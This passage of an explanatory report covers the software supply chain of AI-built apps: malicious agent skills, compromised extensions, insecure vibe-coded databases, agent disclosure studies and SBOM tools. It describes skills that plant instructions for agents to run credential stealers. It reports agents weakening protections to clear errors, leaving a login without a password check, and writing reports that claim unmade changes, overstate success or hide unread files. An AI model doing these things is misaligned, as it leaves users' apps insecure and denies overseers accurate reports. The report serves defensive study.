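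The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, this step would nearly always fail because of errors in the malicious code. But the extension also sent details about the computer to the attacker and left programs that could keep running after the user uninstalled it.

In that first notice, Cursor listed one affected version, 2.1.313, and reported no evidence that others were affected. Two weeks later it listed 2.1.312 as well. Both look like ordinary version numbers, so a developer who knew which version they had installed would still have needed some way to check that its contents were genuine.

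The attacker got in partly through saved agent sessions. Cursor had shared some of these with a supplier, Fireworks, for training models. The attacker obtained the access key and copied the sessions, a few of which still contained credentials. With those, the attacker reached some of Cursor's internal tools and found the credential for the marketplace. A saved session is worth keeping because it may be the only record of why an agent chose a package, but whoever keeps it also has to protect any credentials it may contain.

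In another case, an attacker made harmless copies of popular skills and changed them later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes imitations of the skills for Paperclip, an AI tool, published under a nearly identical name. They were exact copies when they appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July 2026. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The imitations ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

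The harmful instructions in these skills were in a separate setup document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip, so reading a skill's main file would not have revealed them. Splitting a skill into several documents is normal because it saves the agent from reading everything at once.

The install counters added up to more than 1.7 million, but this isn't the number of victims, because the counters include repeat installs by the same user and the total adds together several skills that often came from the same repository. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that removing a skill from the marketplace doesn't remove it from computers where people have installed it.

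The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills remained malicious for three weeks. This comparison covers only one attacker, but the difference is large. Many companies automatically check new PyPI packages and have years of practice at it.

Skill marketplaces' scanners can miss malicious skills. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that another attacker had been publishing fake copies of popular Claude Code skills since July, and that one of them was still on skills.sh in late November after passing three security scans. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) counts 487 public repositories that still contained the malware on 26 November. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged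 to real developers whose projects the attacker had altered using a stolen access token.

### How common malicious skills are

Confirmed malicious skills are a tiny share of those on the marketplaces. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 in a collection of 98,380, about one in 630. A single attacker accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and found 82 that hid something harmful behind a useful function, about one in 1,650. The second figure is a minimum because people reviewed only a sample of the skills the scan flagged.

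The marketplaces' own scanners give a very different impression. They flag 6% of skills as suspicious on SkillsDirectory, 23% on Skills.sh and 46.8% on ClawHub, according to *Context Matters: Repository-Aware Security Analysis of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Attackers have run large campaigns on ClawHub, but it seems unlikely that nearly half of its skills are dangerous. Most of these warnings are probably false alarms or rely on a very broad definition of "suspicious". Users who see a warning on almost every second skill will have trouble telling which warnings matter, much like the developers who complained about too many vulnerability alerts.

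Most of the attacks are familiar from ordinary packages. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories and found that they came largely from a few big campaigns, with common aims such as stealing credentials. One skill used a technique more specific to agents, a hook that kept the skill running. Deleting such a skill's folder might not be enough, because the hook is in a different file.

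### Settings in the finished application

Suppose the agent stores the web app's data with Supabase, the hosted database and login service. The visitor's browser can then contact the database directly, using a key from the page's code. Any visitor can find this key, and that is intentional. The protection comes from rules inside the database, known as row-level security, which determine the rows that each visitor may read or change. For a table of private notes, the rules might begin like this:

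```
alter table notes enable row level security;
create policy "own notes" on notes
  for select using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The line that starts with `alter table` turns the protection on, and the policy below it lets signed-in visitors read only their own notes. If the agent leaves both out, anyone with the key can normally read everyone's notes. The owner may not notice, because the app works just as well without the rules. The agent makes a similar choice about file storage, where an uploaded document can be private or open to anyone with its address.

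Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, launched without these rules. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by the security company Wiz. Wiz's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found its Supabase key within minutes. The key let them read and change the entire production database. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, Wiz's Gal Nagli explains that the key would have been safe to expose if row-level security had been in place.

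The database held 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, according to TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*. An attacker could have used the tokens to post as any of the agents. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps, which people build by describing what they want to an AI.

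It isn't clear whether Moltbook's agent ever mentioned the rules, or whether the founder saw a warning and ignored it. A list of packages wouldn't have helped him much either way. It could have listed the right version of Supabase's library, with no known vulnerabilities, while the database was open to everyone.

An advisory can cover a missing setting. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites one about Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests. The advisory has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and concerns inadequate row-level security in the databases behind sites that Lovable generated. But Lovable is not one of those sites' packages, so a scanner that compares lockfiles with advisories would probably not alert the owners.

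To see how common unsafe apps are, Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. They picked 200 at random from the 984 web apps that were online and had AI agents audit each one four times. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After a further automated check, two of the researchers examined the remaining candidates and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities.

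They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). In 64%, visitors could see or do something that should have been off limits, a type of fault called broken access control. One of these apps, a healthcare platform, exposed a large amount of customer information. Security misconfigurations affected 36.5% of the apps.

Only 135 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (11.4%) were in configuration rather than in the app's own code. Nearly half of those 135 were supply chain problems, a category that includes outdated and untrustworthy packages. Only one of the 339 access control faults was in configuration, so a missing check in the code may be more typical than a missing setting like Moltbook's. But it is unclear whether the researchers counted database rules, which developers often write as code, as code or as configuration.

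The researchers also used the code, its comments and its history to examine how the vulnerabilities had come about. They traced 100 to repairs in which the agent had weakened or bypassed a protection to get rid of an error. Another 174 came from shortcuts suitable only for a demonstration, and 50 from tasks that the agent had postponed and never finished. In one live app, the sign-in code looked up the visitor's email address but didn't check a password. The agent had written in a comment that the password check should come later, adding, "For now, just log them in."

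That comment recorded the problem and the reason for it, but the owner would have seen a working login page and would have had to read the code to find the comment.

People can cause these faults too. In one project, `CLAUDE.md` contained an instruction to disguise a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher and store it in the repository, and the agent did so. Deng and colleagues attribute nine vulnerabilities to unsafe instructions. The real number may be higher, since they could count only instructions still visible in the project.

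The study had no comparison group of similar human-written apps, so the 91% doesn't show that agents build less secure apps than people do. The sample included only apps with public code and very little human involvement. The researchers also didn't ask the owners what they knew, so the share of unsafe settings that surprised them is unknown.

Of the measures tested, prompts that asked for a production-ready app and agent setups with extra security guidance reduced the number of vulnerabilities most, but neither eliminated them.

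## What the agent reports and what its user understands

Most people learn what an agent has done from the message it writes at the end of a task or from its description of a pull request, rather than from the comments in the code. What they then know depends on what the agent included and how much of it they understood.

### Measuring disclosure

An agent asked to add a login may write `import bcrypt` or run `pip3 install passlib` without mentioning either package in its reply, as Lulla and Zhang point out. They define two measures of how well an agent discloses such additions. Completeness is the share of the added packages that the agent's message names. Accuracy is the share of the named packages that the agent really did add. Suppose an agent's work on the web app looks like this (the names are again made up):

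```
added:      login-kit, mail-sender, form-check, date-text
mentioned:  login-kit, mail-sender, rate-guard
```

The agent's message names three packages. Two of them are among the four the agent added, so accuracy is 67% (two of three) and completeness is 50% (two of four). The third, rate-guard, is wrong because the agent tried it and then removed it. If the message had named only login-kit, accuracy would have been 100% and completeness 25%, and the user would have had no hint that the other three packages were missing.

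Lulla and Zhang count only packages that the new code uses. An agent that named login-kit would therefore get full credit for it without mentioning the eight transitive packages that came with it.

A short script can compare the manifest before and after the task and add any changes in direct dependencies to the message, so nobody needs to rely on the agent's memory for them. The script can't give the agent's reasons, and it would miss code that the agent had copied or written itself.

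### An experiment still waiting for results

Lulla and Zhang's planned experiment would measure both quantities in Claude Code and Codex. They registered nine hypotheses in advance:

| What the researchers change | What they expect |
|---|---|
| An instruction file that favours libraries, or favours new code | The agent's choices change |
| The same instruction in a skill instead | A weaker effect than the file has |
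| An MCP server that searches the registry | The agent uses libraries more often |
| Permission checks switched on | The agent stops to ask about libraries |
| A strict prohibition instead of a preference | The agent obeys more often |
| An instruction to use a library, with none named | The agent keeps choosing the same few |
| A list of allowed or banned libraries | The agent picks different ones |
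| An instruction to list every new library | The list is still incomplete |
| The same instruction | The list still contains wrong names |

The agents will build five programs, including a web server and a message broker, in both Python and JavaScript. Each program is built in five stages, and every stage includes at least one feature that the agents could either import or write themselves. Each session starts from the same files in a fresh environment.

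The test of completeness looks fair, because the researchers will first refine the instruction until it reliably produces a list in trial runs. The accuracy hypothesis is too easy to confirm, since one wrong name in one session would be enough. The size of the error will be more informative than whether the hypothesis is confirmed. The five programs may also be an awkward choice, because they come from a tradition of tutorials on building well-known systems from scratch, and agents that have learned from those tutorials may add few packages.

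No results seem to have appeared yet. The available evidence is about how well agents describe their work in general.

### Descriptions of pull requests

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from the popular repositories in AIDev. It scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent with the code.

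The rate for chores was 4.0% (24 of 600). Chores, as Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) define them in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, are usually housekeeping such as dependency updates. It is unclear how many of the 24 involved packages.

The scoring method makes many mistakes. When the researchers compared it with 600 descriptions they had labelled by hand, its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, so about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not badly wrong, and it missed 45% of those that were. Correcting for both errors would raise the 1.7% to about 2.4%. The true figure could be even higher, because the researchers picked the 600 partly by score and may have undercounted the misses among the many descriptions that scored well.

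They also sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by what was wrong with them:

- 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made.
- 22.0% understated the scope, leaving out significant changes.
- 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

Many of the changes that agents described but didn't make were probably planned work that they never finished. GitHub Copilot's descriptions had this fault most often. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers merged only 28.3% of the pull requests with flagged descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest.

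An undisclosed package would belong with the understated changes, but the study didn't measure whether agents disclosed the dependencies they added. If an agent added login-kit and wrote two good paragraphs about the new sign-in page without naming the package, the description would probably score well on all three counts.

Ogenrwot and Businge reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing the text of pull request descriptions with the text of the changes. Agents' descriptions were as close to the changes as humans' descriptions, or slightly closer. On one measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, agents averaged 0.936 and humans 0.929. However, about three-quarters of each group's descriptions scored above 0.9, so the measure may not separate good descriptions from mediocre ones, and omitting one package name would hardly affect the score. The comparison also covers only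 merged pull requests.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both suggest that an agent's description usually gives the right general idea of the change, but a reviewer who wants to know about one line in the manifest needs more detail.

### The message at the end of a session

Someone working alone may see only the agent's last message. Two studies examined these messages in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with agents in their own repositories. Most of the sessions used Claude Code.

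*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final messages from 5,851 sessions with logs of what the agents had done. The messages referred to about one action in eleven, but this ratio makes them look less complete than they were. Sessions averaged about 65 actions and final messages about four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated the login pages" would therefore account for one edit even if there had been ten. Users also don't need a list of every file the agent opened, and an agent could mention one action in eleven and still name every package it installed. None of the six types of action in the study was installing packages.

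The messages left out just as much when the session later needed human correction as when it didn't. Readers therefore can't tell from how much a message covers whether something went wrong.

The same researchers also tried to measure accuracy, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge many of the claims, but they abandoned the results. In a sample, a human reader found 63 claims that the log did not support, and the model had accepted 37 of them.

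Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 messages by hand for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence in the session. In one session, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code and said that it "ensures tables exist", but the code discarded every database command it was supposed to run, and the same errors came back when the user restarted the server.

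The 37% and 1.7% figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues read each message claim by claim and counted any message with at least one bad claim. Gong and colleagues used a rough automatic score to find descriptions that were badly wrong overall.

Yang and colleagues studied 339 agent claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. An agent may therefore be more likely to claim wrongly that the login works than that it added login-kit. But users challenge problems they notice, such as a failed login, and they have no claim to challenge if the agent never mentions a package. The study's definition also didn't cover omissions.

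Sorting out a challenged claim took, on average, another 4.3 messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. Automatic checks could save some of that time and effort. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the full session and a guide to the common types of error, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful messages. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 points lower.

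### Learning a library with and without AI

Even a complete and accurate message helps only if the reader understands it. Before agents, developers often learned how a library behaved by building something small with it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how that learning changes when an AI can write the code.

In the experiment, 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it as fast as they could. A random half also had a chat assistant, running GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

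*AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (divyavanmahajan, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's article about the study, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them themselves. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone who had it finished both exercises, while four people without it did not.

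The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| Habit | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
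| Started with questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Still, the people in the first row let the AI write their code and apparently learned as much as anyone, and they spent only four or five minutes longer than those who left everything to the AI.

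A chat assistant requires more involvement than an agent does, because the user has to ask for code and put it in place. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further. But their quiz tested knowledge of one library, not whether people knew what was in their program.

### What people can say about their own program

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their code without seeing it. For some questions, they had to pick out their program's functions from a list that included false ones. A fair test of whether someone knows which packages an app uses would look much the same.

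The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but scored much lower on the questions. When everyone extended their own game without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, despite starting from better code. Among the agent users, the seven who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78%, and the six who accepted them automatically by sending another prompt scored 62%. Even those who accepted changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average. The agent ran GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, but people wouldn't necessarily read more of a better model's code.

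A study by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, suggests that people do retain something from code they have prompted for. Each of 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third method that the participant had never seen:

| | Written alone | Written with the chatbot | Never seen |
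|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found by remembering the original code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The chatbot saved ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute of searching, plus a few missed errors. But these were single methods that people had worked on within the same session, and some participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had stopped as soon as the tests passed and said, "That's a problem for my future self."

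Professionals can also deliver working software that they can't explain. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used Copilot's agent to add features to an unfamiliar program of about 67,000 lines. One developer's code passed 112 of the 136 tests, but the developer scored 0 out of 14 for explaining the process and the solution, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another developer scored 10 for the explanation, though their code passed only 31 tests.

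The other eight either did well on both or worse on both. Four of them averaged 104.5 tests and scored 10.8 for their explanations, although they spent only 1.5% of their time looking at code. They watched the agent work for about a quarter of the session and often tried out the running program. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that someone can understand software reasonably well without reading much of it.

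### The case for asking when you need to know

One of the students in Balepur and colleagues' study asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when the AI could build it. The student has a reasonable case. Developers never knew most of their transitive dependencies, and a lockfile is more reliable than anyone's memory. An agent can read the lockfile in seconds, look up each package, and explain it at whatever level the person needs. On this view, it is enough to be able to find out what a package does when the need arises, and memorizing package names is a poor use of time.

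AI explanations can teach people too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it. The paper also reviews other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, which found that assistance made people worse at working alone afterwards, especially those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

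Of the four questions about a component, the agent is best at answering whether the software contains a package and in which version, because it can read the files again. It can also find components that a package scanner would miss, such as a home-made cache in `src/cache.py`.

The agent has to read the files, however. In the tests in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Looking up one package is presumably much easier than those reviews, and the user can easily check the result by asking for the output of `npm ls random-id` instead of a summary. That command lists every place where the project uses the package.

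The reason for a choice, however, may not be in any file. Suppose the web app's owner told the agent that customers' passwords must stay on the company's own server, and the agent chose login-kit for that reason. A year later, a new developer asks why the app uses login-kit. If nobody kept the session or wrote the reason down, an agent may answer that the package is popular and easy to set up, which could be true but isn't why it was chosen. The developer might then replace login-kit with a hosted service, which would move the passwords off the company's server.

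A reconstructed reason can still help someone judge whether login-kit is a good choice today, and a fresh assessment may be better for that than last year's. But reconstruction can't recover a constraint that existed only in a conversation, or show that the agent first tried a better package that failed to install. Someone has to record that information when the agent makes the choice.

To find out who looks after a component, an agent can look up the outside publisher on the registry page. It can also check who added the line to the project's manifest, but that may be the agent itself or a person who approved the change without noticing the line. If nobody ever took on the job of updating login-kit, the agent can't find anyone in the project who is responsible for it.

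People also have to think to ask. An automatic alert can prompt them when an advisory is published, but nothing similar prompts the owner of a database with no access rules, who may never have heard of row-level security. That owner could still ask whether a stranger can read the app's data, then try to read it from a browser that isn't signed in.

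## How bills of materials are made and what they miss

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a piece of software, usually with their versions, identifiers and relationships. A lockfile contains similar information, but every package manager has its own lockfile format, and a company's customers rarely see the file. An SBOM uses a standard format that other people's tools can read.

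### What an entry contains

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security nonprofit OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes both as formal standards with similar core features. A CycloneDX file for the web app might begin like this, with the entries for other packages left out:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
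  "metadata": { "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z" },
  "components": [{
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "login-kit-1",
    "supplier": { "name": "Example Login Project" },
    "name": "login-kit",
    "version": "4.2.3",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a3f9..." }],
    "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }],
    "purl": "pkg:npm/login-kit@4.2.3"
  }],
  "dependencies": [{
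    "ref": "login-kit-1",
    "dependsOn": ["password-hash-1", "session-store-1", "token-sign-1"]
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `bomFormat`, `specVersion` | The format and its version, so that a program can read the file |
| `timestamp` | When someone made the list |
| `type` | The kind of component, here a library |
| `bom-ref` | A label that connects entries within this file |
| `supplier` | The person or organization that supplies the component |
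| `name`, `version` | The same as in the lockfile |
| `hashes` | A fingerprint of the component's contents, which changes if the contents do |
| `licenses` | The terms of use |
| `purl` | The "package URL", which combines registry, name and version in one identifier |
| `dependencies` | Which components require which others |

SPDX files contain much the same information as CycloneDX files, but under different field names. They also list the program itself among the packages, while CycloneDX lists it separately.

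In 2021, the NTIA, a US government agency, published seven minimum elements for an SBOM: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, the SBOM's author, and a timestamp. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, replaced that list in July 2026. It adds the licence and the hash, among other elements, and renames the supplier the "producer".

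### Four ways to make the list

People almost always use a tool to make an SBOM, and what the tool can find depends on where it looks:

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the manifest | login-kit, often only as a version range | The eight packages that came with login-kit |
| Reading the lockfile | All nine packages, with exact versions | Copied or generated code, and anything installed another way |
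| Observing the build | Packages and files the build uses, including those that scripts download | Anything added after the build |
| Inspecting the finished program | The files that users receive | The names and versions of packages whose code has been merged |

Some tools also search the source code for imports, which can reveal a package that no manifest lists. Observing the build takes more preparation because someone has to set up the recording beforehand. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) reports that most tools instead scan package metadata after the build.

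### Precision and recall

Suppose a program has 120 components. A tool lists 90, and 80 of those are really in the program. Researchers describe such a result with two numbers:

```
precision = 80 / 90  = 89%   (share of listed components that are real)
recall    = 80 / 120 = 67%   (share of real components that are listed)
```

The list has 10 wrong entries and lacks 40 components. A wrong entry wastes time, but a reader can see and check it. A missing component is usually worse for security, because nothing on the list would prompt anyone to look for it.

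Both numbers depend on what counts as part of the program. If the 40 missing components are all testing tools that never reach users, recall is 67% for the project but 100% for the finished product.

### With and without a lockfile

The treatment of testing tools explains much of an otherwise alarming result. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three free tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars each. They generated a new lockfile for every project and measured what share of its packages each tool listed. They then removed the lockfiles and tried again:

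| | Syft | Trivy | cdxgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, with lockfile | 43.78% | 32.71% | 98.72% |
| Rust, with lockfile | 100% | 83.85% | 99.34% |
| JavaScript, no lockfile | Empty list | Empty list | Nearly complete if the project installs |
| Rust, no lockfile | Empty list | Empty list | 3.2% |

Syft and Trivy scored badly on JavaScript mainly because they often leave out development dependencies. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program but none of the 4,930 needed only for development, so its recall was 31%.

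Prado and colleagues want both kinds included and labelled, since attackers also target development tools. A company that only wants to know what its customers are running might reasonably prefer the shorter list.

The empty lists are harder to defend because Syft and Trivy produced them without an error or warning, so a reader could take them to mean the program had no dependencies. Many libraries leave the lockfile out of their repositories. When cdxgen found no lockfile in a JavaScript project, it tried to install the project and list what was installed. For Rust it only read the manifest, which explains the 3.2%.

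### GitHub's automatic lists

GitHub can generate a software bill of materials (SBOM) for a repository without the owner installing anything. For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues collected these SBOMs for 10,000 popular repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None of the SBOMs named a supplier for the program or for any direct dependency, so none met the NTIA's 2021 minimum.

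For 600 of the projects, the researchers also worked out the real dependencies, using each language's own tools, and checked the lists from four generators against them. Each cell shows precision, then recall:

| | GitHub | Microsoft SBOM Tool | Trivy | Syft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 33.7% / 57.3% | 44.4% / 66.4% | 20.3% / 32.3% | 13.2% / 34.1% |
| Java | 46.8% / 38.2% | 79.3% / 98.4% | 55.7% / 54.9% | 55.7% / 36.9% |
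| JavaScript | 88.2% / 86.7% | 87.9% / 80.3% | 65.1% / 26.5% | 63.8% / 40.0% |

GitHub did best on JavaScript, but the JavaScript sample included only projects with a lockfile. Trivy and Syft had low recall on JavaScript, close to what Prado and colleagues found, presumably for the same reason. On Python, GitHub usually listed more components than Microsoft's tool but found a smaller share of the real ones.

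GitHub's lists also gave a version for every transitive package they included, but they left out everything beneath a direct dependency that had no version. An owner whose manifest named a package without a version might therefore see that package but none of the packages it had brought in.

### Suppliers and licences

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic figures, in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*. They ran the October 2024 and October 2025 versions of six tools on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python. To measure accuracy, they checked the 2024 lists for 100 Python projects against 660 packages they had verified by hand. The most accurate tool for suppliers, cdxgen, got 18.15% right, and the most accurate for licences, Microsoft's tool, got 18.49% right.

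The supplier result fits the other studies. In tests by Prado and colleagues, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen never filled in the supplier field. Microsoft's tool filled it in for 62% of the Python entries that Wang and colleagues examined, but it was right less than 10% of the time in their accuracy test. Checking only for empty fields would have missed most of those errors.

The licence result doesn't hold for every language. In the JavaScript projects that Bhuiyan and colleagues checked, GitHub gave the correct licence for 94.7% of the components it had correctly identified. For Python, the best tool was correct for only 27.6%.

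The hand-checked projects averaged fewer than seven packages each, so the reference list probably omitted many transitive packages. A tool that correctly listed them would have scored lower on precision. Nearly three-quarters of the 660 packages had no declared version, and the researchers marked a tool wrong if it supplied one. This rule sensibly penalized guesses, but it also penalized a tool that had looked up the version the installer would choose.

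### Unclear standards, faulty tools and missing data

Wang and colleagues also found that pairs of tools agreed on an average of only 7.84% of packages for C/C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. One of the six tools, ScanCode, found none of the 660 Python packages. Excluding it raises the averages, but only to between 10% and 16%.

Some of the disagreement comes from questions that the standards leave open. SPDX and CycloneDX specify how to describe a component but not exactly which components to include, so a tool can leave out development dependencies without breaking the rules. Naming is another open question, because a JavaScript project can install one package under another's name. For example, a project called spectrum used `@hot-loader/react-dom` under the name `react-dom`. Syft listed the real name, while Trivy and cdxgen listed the alias. Someone comparing the lists would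 see two different components, and searching for advisories under each name might give different results.

Other differences are mistakes that the tools' developers can fix without waiting for a new standard. In one project, Trivy correctly left out a development package called escodegen but kept source-map, which was there only because escodegen needed it. Trivy then listed source-map as if the app required it directly. To find copied libraries, cdxgen searches for names and versions in file names, which sometimes produced nonsense components such as `for@license`. It also skipped any lockfile in a folder named `examples`.

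Often the version is missing because the project itself doesn't record it. GitHub's lists had no version for 9,575 Python entries, and for 62% of them the project's `requirements.txt` named the package without a version. A better scanner could look up today's version, but not the one the developer installed last year.

Prado and colleagues attribute most of the differences they found to choices the standards allow, rather than to errors. Standards bodies could settle these choices, but tests by Wang and colleagues found that agreement between tools did not improve between 2024 and 2025. The average tool's new lists matched only about half of the packages on its old ones, so a company that updates its SBOM tool may see components appear or disappear when its software hasn't changed.

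### Files that belong to no package

Even a perfect copy of the lockfile would leave out files that no package manager installed. Reddypalle and colleagues looked for such files in Docker images, which bundle a program with the system files it needs to run. They took Debian- and Ubuntu-based images from the 5,000 most downloaded and excluded every file they could trace to a package or to a language's usual package folders. Every image had some files left, with an average of 30% and a median of 21%.

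Most of these files are probably harmless, such as leftover templates. The researchers then kept only files that the program could reach when it started, or that looked like passwords or keys. That left about 1% of all files, few enough for a person to check.

A Docker image for the automation tool Jenkins contained the secret keys that a server uses to prove its identity, so everyone who used the image had the same keys. In another image, for the certificate tool acme.sh, a broad copy command had included a file with a GitHub access token. A later command deleted the file, but Docker kept the earlier layer, so anyone could recover the token.

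The problem varies with how people assemble software. The researchers found no such hidden files in the top 1,000 Java packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry. The problem was much worse in extensions for the editor VS Code, where most developers use a bundler, a program that merges many packages into one file and removes the labels that identify them. Some extensions also contained `.claude/` and `.copilot/` folders with saved agent sessions and credentials, which the developers presumably published by accident.

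A wrong entry can be more misleading than a missing one. In 57 Jenkins plugins, a library's actual version differed from the one the plugin declared. An SBOM made from the declaration could show a safe version while the plugin contained a vulnerable one.

Reddypalle and colleagues recommend recording what goes into a program as it is built, instead of reconstructing the list afterwards. SBOMit, for example, makes SBOMs from signed records of the build steps. The researchers did not measure how many of the untracked files this approach would have caught.

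### What this means for software built by agents

The web app is an easy case for an SBOM tool if its lockfile is in the repository. An agent that edits `package.json` directly, instead of running `npm install`, can leave the lockfile out of date. A team can catch this by running `npm ci` in its automated tests, because that command fails if the two files don't match.

Python needs more care, since many projects have only a `requirements.txt`, which may not show the exact version the installer chose.

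The cache in `src/cache.py` would normally have no entry of its own. However, CISA counts a team's own code as a component if people can identify and track it as an independent unit. A team could therefore give the cache a name and a version, but would have to tell the tool to list it.

An app's SBOM usually omits the agent's own tools too, such as MCP servers. One could argue for leaving them out because they never reach users, but some SBOMs include testing tools, which don't reach users either. SBOMs also don't list settings such as database access rules, because these aren't components.

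A good SBOM can show whether the app contains login-kit and which version. It gives much less information about who looks after the package. The most relevant field is the supplier field, but tools usually leave it empty, and even a correct entry would identify the outside producer rather than the person on the project who installs updates.

None of the new or changed elements in CISA's list covers who chose a component or why. The "SBOM author" is whoever created the SBOM. A team could write its reasons in SPDX's free-text annotations, but without an agreed field, another company's software couldn't identify them as reasons. Even with such a field, an SBOM tool couldn't fill it in from a lockfile.

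### Bills of materials for models and agents

Several groups want to extend SBOMs to AI, but most of this work is about products that contain an AI model. The web app was written by an AI and contains no model, so a list of models and training data would add nothing to its SBOM.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems in May to supplement the ordinary ones. The AI elements are voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). SPDX and CycloneDX already have fields for AI models, but few people use them, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026).

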